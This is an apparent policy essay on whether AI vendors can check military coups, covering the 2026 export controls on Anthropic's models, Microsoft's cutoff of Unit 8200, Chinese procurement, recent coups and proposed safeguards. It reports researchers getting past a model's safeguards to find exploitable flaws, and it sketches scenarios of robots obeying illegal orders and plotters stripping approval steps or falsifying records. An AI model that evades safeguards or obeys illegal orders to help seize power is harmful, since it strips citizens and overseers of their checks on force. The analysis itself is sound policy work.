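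At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company three months ahead of its rivals leads by 3.5 points, which is hard to detect. If progress became seven times as fast, as it recently did on OpenAI's own training measure, a three-month lead would be 24.5 points, or nearly two years of progress at today's rate. But faster progress would not necessarily leave one company that far ahead, because rivals might close the gap.

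Amodei includes AI companies in his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one. He ranks them below the Chinese government, democracies with strong AI and non-democratic countries with large data centres. He thinks AI companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is less reassuring when an army depends on a company, because a company whose models ran an army would already be working inside a state's infrastructure. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Those people could be officers, politicians or the company's own staff.

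A company has outgrown its government's control before. The East India Company had a private army of at least 200,000 men by 1803, about twice the size of Britain's, according to accounts that Herbst cites. Parliament spent decades trying to control the company, and the Crown took India from it only after the uprising of 1857. But unlike an AI vendor, the company paid its own soldiers and ruled its own territory.

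The proposed remedies are meant to keep any one company from becoming indispensable or disloyal. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outside inspectors checking both. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Davidson and colleagues want governments to make sure no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several providers, although this gives a military faction more firms to ask for help.

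## Does the argument hold outside the United States?

The Pentagon buys its AI from American firms. Most other armed forces have no frontier vendor at home and must import their AI. Their soldiers could not arrest a foreign vendor's executives, but the vendor's government could decide whether the service continues. China has its own vendors, but its laws give them little room to refuse the state. Most of the armies that have staged coups in recent years make little use of AI.

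### Countries that import their AI

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from the two countries.

The 90 per cent figure is rough. It comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, which relied on Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters. Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the clusters' performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025, but its data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and have since been retired. The country shares also reflect where clusters are rather than who owns them, and American firms run data centres abroad. Even if the figure is far off, most countries would still be renting or importing computing power.

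Many governments want to change this. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing national AI projects, up from 16 governments in 2023, according to CNAS (2026). More than 60 per cent of the projects disclose a foreign partner, usually American, and NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. That day, the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It disagreed with the order but obeyed, and shut off both models for everyone.

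Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

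The Commerce Department relied on a new legal basis when it treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein found in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

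The episode shows that the dependence argument needs Washington's cooperation more than the vendor's. If Washington wanted to stop a faction in another country from using American models, it could send a similar letter, whether or not the vendor agreed. Complying would be easier than sorting users by nationality, because the vendor knows which accounts a foreign defence ministry pays for. But the cutoff would also affect loyal officers who shared those accounts. Washington could restore access for some users later, as it did on 26 June when it exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, but that took two weeks.

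The US government might also hesitate to cut off a junta's AI if it had interests in the country. After soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, the United States, which had about a thousand troops and a drone base there, waited until October to call the takeover a coup, a finding that restricts aid by law. A government with such interests could also cut off an elected government that it disliked.

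In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues against reading the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right about the motive, but customers in allied countries still lost access to the models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

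Such warnings can weaken a foreign vendor's hold over time. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China all built their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. For AI, they advise governments to keep open-weight or licensed models on computers in their own countries, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They are concerned with cyber defence and do not discuss coups, but a government that took their advice would have a model that no foreigner could switch off, and a faction that captured the data centre could use it.

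The June order also left Anthropic's other models running. A faction facing a similar order might lose only the newest one.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft, on its own initiative, cut off services to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military. The unit had begun moving intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, after its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. It built a system there to store and search the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. A data centre in the Netherlands held up to 8,000 terabytes of calls, according to sources quoted in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article reprinted by the Irish Examiner.

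Microsoft had already looked for abuses and missed this one. After employees protested about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that two reviews, which included interviews with dozens of staff, had found no breach of its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did in other companies' clouds, but the phone calls were on Microsoft's own machines.

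The Guardian and two Israeli outlets exposed the system on 6 August. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September, 50 days after the article, its president told staff what it had decided. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, wrote that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Its cyber security work for Israel continued. As of May 2026 it had imposed no further sanctions on the Israeli military, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*

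By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had apparently moved its data. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to store them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that military officials told Israeli reporters the unit had backed everything up and the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had good reason to play down the damage, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the archive went.

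The warning made a great difference because copying 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit connection takes about a week at full speed. If Microsoft had closed the account without notice, the unit could have lost whatever it had not already copied. A faction that kept its files on a vendor's cloud would be equally vulnerable on the first night of a coup if the vendor knew which account to close. Microsoft could disable particular subscriptions without cutting off the rest of the ministry, which is more precise than denying Starlink to a whole area.

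Microsoft had difficulty detecting the surveillance, which had gone on for about three years. Its investigators worked from bills, emails and other business records and never opened the ministry's files, because the company promises customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain. A plot that lasted a few months could easily escape the same kind of review.

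A vendor's local employees are the most likely to notice a plot abroad, but they may have friends in the army, depend on its business, or have served in it themselves. Microsoft's staff in Israel might have been able to tell head office more about how the ministry used the company's systems. The head of the Israeli sales office left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports claims that local managers had not been fully open about that use.

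The Israeli military also had other suppliers. Globes cites estimates that by May 2026 its computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Amazon and Google hold Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus. According to documents that The Guardian obtained and The Wire described, the contract bars the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service.

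When one vendor objected, the Israeli army shifted work towards Amazon and Google, which had promised the state not to object. In a mutiny, the two firms could argue that the officers involved had no right to rely on that promise, but the contract gives their lawyers one more reason to wait for proof that a mutiny is happening. Berger predicts that if firms often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

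### China

Chinese vendors have broad legal duties to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, including the military's. The National Security Law of 2015 requires them to give the police, the security services and relevant military bodies "necessary support and assistance". The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation.

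Lawyers disagree about how much China's intelligence law can compel, because it requires people to cooperate "according to law". But a Chinese firm has no independent court in which to challenge the government, as Anthropic did in the United States in 2026.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, so these laws would not entitle officers who turned against the party's leaders to a firm's help. A Chinese vendor would have as much legal reason to refuse them as an American vendor would. But if the leaders themselves used the army to tighten their hold on power, the vendor would have to help.

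The makers of China's best-known models may never get to choose whether the military uses them, because they publish the weights. The US-based Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that the Chinese military had sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months. In an investigation republished by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

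Some of the tenders concern command. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A tender shows that someone in the army wants a product, but not that the product works or that soldiers use it. There is some evidence of delivery. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, cites a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing publicly available information.

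In that arrangement the contractor is the vendor, and DeepSeek may not even be a party to the deal. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still led, making up eleven of the fifteen biggest winners. These contractors would be better placed than DeepSeek to obstruct a faction, because their engineers install and maintain the systems, but they are also much closer to the officers.

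### Coups since 2020

At least eleven military coups succeeded between August 2020 and November 2025. Some lists add Chad, where the army installed the late president's son in April 2021.

| Coup | Who acted | What they did first |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Soldiers from a base near the capital | Arrested the president, who resigned on television that night |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | The army's commanders | Arrested elected leaders before dawn and cut phone and internet service |
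| Mali, May 2021 | Officers behind the 2020 coup | Arrested the interim president and prime minister |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Special forces | Seized the president in the capital |
| Sudan, October 2021 | The army's commanders | Arrested the prime minister and cut internet service |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Mutinous soldiers | Detained the president and announced it on television |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Junior officers | Removed the leader of the January coup |
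| Niger, July 2023 | The presidential guard | Held the president in his residence |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Officers led by the head of the presidential guard | Announced a takeover on television just after the election result |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | An army administrative unit | Joined street protests, then took power after the president fled |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Senior officers | Detained the president a day before the election result was due |

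No AI vendor is known to have had any part in these coups. An officer might have used a chatbot to help write his statement without anyone finding out, but AI seems unlikely to have changed the outcome. In Niger and Gabon, the president's own guards took him prisoner. Niger's army command endorsed the coup the next day to avoid a fight among its own troops, much as Singh's theory would predict.

Two of these coups show what foreign suppliers can achieve after a takeover. Myanmar's new rulers ordered phone companies to shut down mobile data, and the Norwegian firm Telenor, which had about 18 million customers there, complied. Telenor later decided to leave the country, partly because it did not want to switch on equipment for intercepting calls. In March 2022 it completed the sale of its business to a Lebanese group whose local partner had reported links to the military, so the regime still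 had the use of the network after Telenor left.

Nigeria, which supplied about 70 per cent of Niger's electricity, cut the power within days of the coup there, and West African governments imposed sanctions. The junta stayed in power, and the governments lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. If a regime can survive sanctions and the loss of something as basic as imported electricity, losing a foreign AI service is unlikely to bring it down while people still do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials.

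### Where a refusal could matter

In the countries that have had these coups, an AI vendor's refusal would currently make almost no difference. Their armies may automate first by buying drones and other weapons with the software already installed. The military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso have received armed drones from the Turkish firm Baykar, and Turkey's government did not stop the sales. As drones become more autonomous, regimes like these may depend more on their suppliers, but the suppliers and their governments have so far been willing to deal with whoever is in power.

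A refusal could matter more in richer countries that rent American AI for military planning and intelligence, such as some Gulf monarchies and US allies. A faction attempting a coup there might lose its best models within hours of a letter from the US government, and could not threaten the people who had cut off its access. But it would probably still have soldiers, older software and an open-weight model, so today the loss would slow its consolidation of power more than it would hinder the coup itself.

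South Korea's martial law crisis suggests how automation could remove a check on seizures of power. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to the parliament, but many of them carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours. Robots that obeyed the president might have kept the lawmakers out. A vendor could then have provided the check that the reluctant soldiers did, if it was still able to disable the robots and did so in time for lawmakers to vote.

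A foreign vendor's refusal may also come to matter less in South Korea. A consortium led by SK Telecom has trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch and published its weights, so nobody abroad can withdraw it. The model is probably weaker than the best American systems. CNAS lists between 1,024 and 1,536 NVIDIA chips and about 73 days of pretraining, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. A training run as large as Grok-3's would take about 70 million chip-hours on similar chips.

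CNAS added ten countries to its index in 2026, including Egypt, Ghana and Pakistan, whose armies have all overthrown governments. Most of these countries' national AI projects are small, and a national project is not a military one. But a faction could seize any model or data centre that a government controls at home and run it without a foreign vendor's permission. Vendors will have the most power over a faction in countries where the government automates its forces with rented foreign services and keeps no working copy.

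## Should private vendors hold this power over armed forces?

A vendor that can disable a military faction's AI can usually disable a lawful army's too, because the same controls work on both. Anyone who wants vendors to restrain coups therefore has to accept some risk that vendors will obstruct an elected government.

### The case against a corporate veto

Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, as concluding from the Anthropic dispute that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute calls this a difference in legitimacy. A democratic state answers to all its people, while a company competes for customers and earns returns for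 investors.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, applied the objection even to terms that almost everyone supports. His example, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), who disagrees with him, was a contract that forbids targeting innocent civilians. Somebody has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and such a contract gives the vendor a say. A term that forbids helping a coup has the same problem. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be commander-in-chief, and a vendor that cut off one of them would be helping to choose the president.

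The danger is greatest in wartime, as even some of Anthropic's supporters accept. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), wrote that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms. He imagines Elon Musk offering Starlink to a Democratic administration while reserving the right to cancel if the military fights a war that Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military can give a private company a "kill switch" on something its operations rely on, even if the condition for using it sounds reasonable.

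The D.C. Circuit majority had a similar worry when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September. It pointed to a dispute over whether the company's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. At the May hearing, covered in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the military would need three months later. The majority concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology is the defence secretary's responsibility.

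That is a reasonable answer if the choice is between a company and a cabinet secretary who answers to an elected president. It is much less reassuring in an executive coup, because the secretary might be one of the plotters. The judges were interpreting a procurement law and had no reason to consider that possibility.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March 2026 that a vendor's veto could not last. Amodei had compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote, in a passage Patel quotes, that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the country would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Wiblin summarises Thompson as arguing that Anthropic could either accept a fully subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

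Thompson's argument suggests a problem with relying on vendors to stop coups. The more a government needs a vendor, the more reason it has to control it, so the vendor might lose its leverage just as that leverage became large enough to matter.

### Replies to the objection

Wiblin accepts much of this as a prediction of how powerful governments behave, but says Thompson goes from predicting the behaviour to excusing it. He also doubts that fear of a private superweapon explains what the Pentagon did. A government with that fear would have worried about every frontier AI company, tightened security against theft and asked Congress for new powers. The Pentagon instead punished one company while signing contracts with that company's rivals.

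Patel rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, first because a bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy and also produced new weapons. Free countries restricted particular uses of those weapons without claiming the right to requisition any factory they wanted. His second reason is that the government could buy AI from several other companies. Patel concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson therefore depends largely on his forecast that the AI industry will remain competitive.

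Anthropic had also asked for less than a veto. Sarah Heck, an Anthropic executive, said under oath that the company had offered contract language disclaiming "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making", according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Wiblin adds that the existing contract did not let Anthropic suddenly cut off the military, even if it strongly objected to how its AI was being used.

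The word "lawful" in Heck's version matters because it leaves a vendor free to refuse to serve a faction. The ban on sudden cut-offs is less helpful because, while it protects an army from losing its AI in battle, it also gives a cautious vendor another reason to delay cutting off service during a coup.

Wiblin replies to Luckey on democracy by arguing that a free country does not force people to work on projects they oppose. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll shows that a vendor's limits can be popular, but the pollsters did not ask whether a company should be able to disable an army. At the May hearing, Judge Henderson called the government's designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios reported.

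Most of Anthropic's defenders agree that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from it. A government lawyer quoted by Courthouse News argued that this would not have been enough, because Congress did not intend agencies to deal with supply chain risks "contract by contract". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a vendor may control while supplying the military than about whether it may refuse to do so.

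### The case for dispersed control

Patel, who joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic, expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years, including soldiers and police. He argues that if developers succeed in making AI do what its users intend, those users will command a workforce that never refuses an order.

His examples show the kind of human refusal that could be lost. In 1989, East German border guards would not shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall, and the regime collapsed. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a nuclear warning station, saw a report of five incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not passing it on. Neither the guards nor Petrov had a legal right to overrule their commanders. If machines replace people like them, a refusal has to come from somewhere else, such as the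 AI's own training or the companies that make it.

Patel would rather have several companies train models with different values, and let users choose, than have the government set the values for all of them. On this view, a vendor's ability to refuse is valuable because it adds one more group whose cooperation a ruler needs. The vendor only has to be separate from the government, not wiser or more democratic. Its refusal becomes important only after courts, legislatures and senior officers have failed.

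But Patel does not think corporate refusals will be enough. He estimates that using an open-weight model to monitor all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States would cost roughly $30 billion a year, assuming one frame per camera every ten seconds, about 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. If that price fell tenfold each year, as he assumes, the annual cost would be $300 million two years later. He expects that even if the three leading companies all refused, another vendor would be able and willing to do the work within about 12 months.

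He values Anthropic's stand mainly because it helps establish a norm against mass surveillance. A norm might also influence the soldiers and officials a faction needs, but only while the faction still needs them.

Wroe thinks the Pentagon's position, which he sums up as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it", is defensible for today's technology when the military answers to civilians. He writes in *Gods and demons* that it will not work once AI is part of all security and civil life, because governments will then have too much at stake to act only as customers and occasional regulators. He expects closer partnerships between companies and the state, and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has raised the prospect of nationalisation.

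Nationalising the AI vendors would address the democratic objection to private control, but it would put the models, the computers and the army under the same head of state. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to make any such project resistant to coups from the start.

### Reforms that work against each other

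Several current proposals would reduce armed forces' dependence on vendors. They are meant to protect lawful commanders, but a faction that captured the same systems would usually be protected too.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with the data systems that models learn from. They trace the loss of that ability to decades of outsourcing that sped up in the 1980s and 1990s. Under their proposal, the government would still buy commercial technology. They accept that rebuilding expertise will be costly and sometimes inefficient, but they think it would restore democratic control over military AI.

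It would also move the power to refuse from company staff to public employees. Government engineers swear to support the Constitution, and they might notice something wrong sooner than a distant vendor would. But a commander could dismiss them or order them out of the building, which is harder to do to a company in another state. Whether the change helped a faction would depend largely on who employed the engineers. A faction could more easily take control of a team that reported to one headquarters than one spread across several agencies.

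Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose making every model in a military system replaceable. Commercial models would summarise information and suggest options, while state-owned software would choose which model to use, apply the rules, record what happened and require a person to approve any important action. If one model became unavailable, the system would switch to another or continue with reduced functions. The paper does not test this design and withholds the inner workings of its method, so it offers no evidence of how well such a system would perform.

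Wei and Shu's test for a buyer is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A system that passes would also keep working for officers who had seized the headquarters. Wei and Shu want the state or an "authorized military institution" to control the system, including when it refuses a task. A faction would not be authorised, but the software would still accept its commands if it had the right passwords.

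Buying military AI from several independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues advise, guards against one disloyal vendor but also gives a faction planning a coup more firms to ask. Governments could reduce this conflict by assigning each vendor a separate part of the force. Suppose three vendors each supply the AI for a third of an army's autonomous drones, and no vendor's model can run on the drones assigned to another. A disloyal vendor could misuse only a third of the fleet, and a faction with one willing vendor could command only that third. If the models were interchangeable, the same faction could eventually run the whole fleet on its one willing vendor's model. However, with separate models, a lawful army would lose a third of its drones if a vendor failed in wartime, and a third of the fleet might still be enough for a coup if the rest of the force stood aside.

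### Restraints that need no corporate veto

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and into their government contracts. Developers would then settle the rules publicly and in advance instead of having to judge each crisis as it happened. The rules could also bind the developers' own leaders.

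A rule to obey the law still requires someone to interpret the law. Patel recalls that a 2001 law allowed the National Security Agency to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the agency interpreted this as permission to collect every phone record in America. A president with cooperative lawyers could similarly present an unlawful order as lawful. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

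People who hold a model's weights could override the rule by retraining the model, and a defence ministry could choose a more compliant model to begin with. Anthropic has adopted such a rule for its general-access models, but it is unclear whether Claude Gov follows it. A vendor that imposes the rule alone also takes a risk, since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling counted restrictions built into Claude among the grounds for excluding it. A vendor would be safer if the government required the rule.

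Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent this, a government could require several officials from separate authorities to approve any large operation by autonomous forces inside the country. But if plotters had captured one of those officials, the same requirement could stop a lawful government from defending itself.

Suppose officials act independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot and, separately, an 80 per cent chance of being reachable in an emergency. These numbers are only illustrative.

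| Approvals required | Chance that plotters have enough officials | Chance that a lawful government can reach enough |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 80% |
| Both of two | 1% | 64% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |

On these assumptions, requiring approval from three of five officials is better in both respects than relying on one. The benefit shrinks if one leader appoints all five, because they are then more likely to join the same plot. Plotters could also threaten officials or, if they controlled the computers, try to remove the approval step from the software.

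The Pentagon already has a limited version of this in a directive, reissued in 2023, that requires several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The officials approve types of weapon, not individual operations, and they all serve under the defence secretary, who can change the directive. It therefore offers some protection against a rogue officer but very little against the secretary or the president.

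**Records for legislatures and courts.** The system that Wei and Shu describe would record which model and version an officer used, what the officer asked, which rules the request triggered and what people did with the answer. Under their proposal, the military operator would keep these records, so a faction that seized the headquarters would also control the evidence against it. Automatically sending a copy to a legislative committee or a court would prevent that, and a sudden gap in the copies would be a warning.

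Legislators would need security clearances and technical staff to understand the records they received. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. Even then, the records would help most during months of planning or a slow executive coup, because few people would have time to read them on the night of a military coup. Whoever ran the computers could also stop or falsify the records, and a president might withhold them on grounds of secrecy.

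Congress has adopted a much weaker measure. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can learn from these reports what the military has approved, but not what a particular command recently asked its AI to do.

**Limits in statute.** Patel concludes that only laws and norms made through the political system can stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance and control. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise argues that the Constitution gives Congress authority over these questions. Congress has acted on one narrow subject, making it US policy in the 2025 act that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2026, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI more broadly.

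A law could also replace the corporate veto with a public one. Congress could, for example, authorize a court to order a vendor to suspend a military account if legislative leaders presented evidence of a coup. The vendor would carry out the order but not decide who the lawful government was. This could work only for services the vendor still controlled, and only if the judges and legislators were free to act.

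Officers already committed to treason will ignore a statute, but their subordinates and suppliers may not, because a clear law gives them a reason to refuse and some protection afterwards. A sitting president has more ways around a statute, since he can veto the bill, press a friendly Congress to repeal an existing law or rely on a generous interpretation of it. Patel fears that a new AI regulator would give him another tool, because an administration could label a model's refusal to obey unconstitutional orders an "autonomy risk" and forbid companies to build models that refuse.

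Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because a leader could not remove some of them alone, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider seizing power. They also think today's leaders have a selfish reason to accept limits, since none can be sure who will control the most powerful AI later. Wiblin similarly says that defence secretaries may trust themselves, but not their successors, with a tool.
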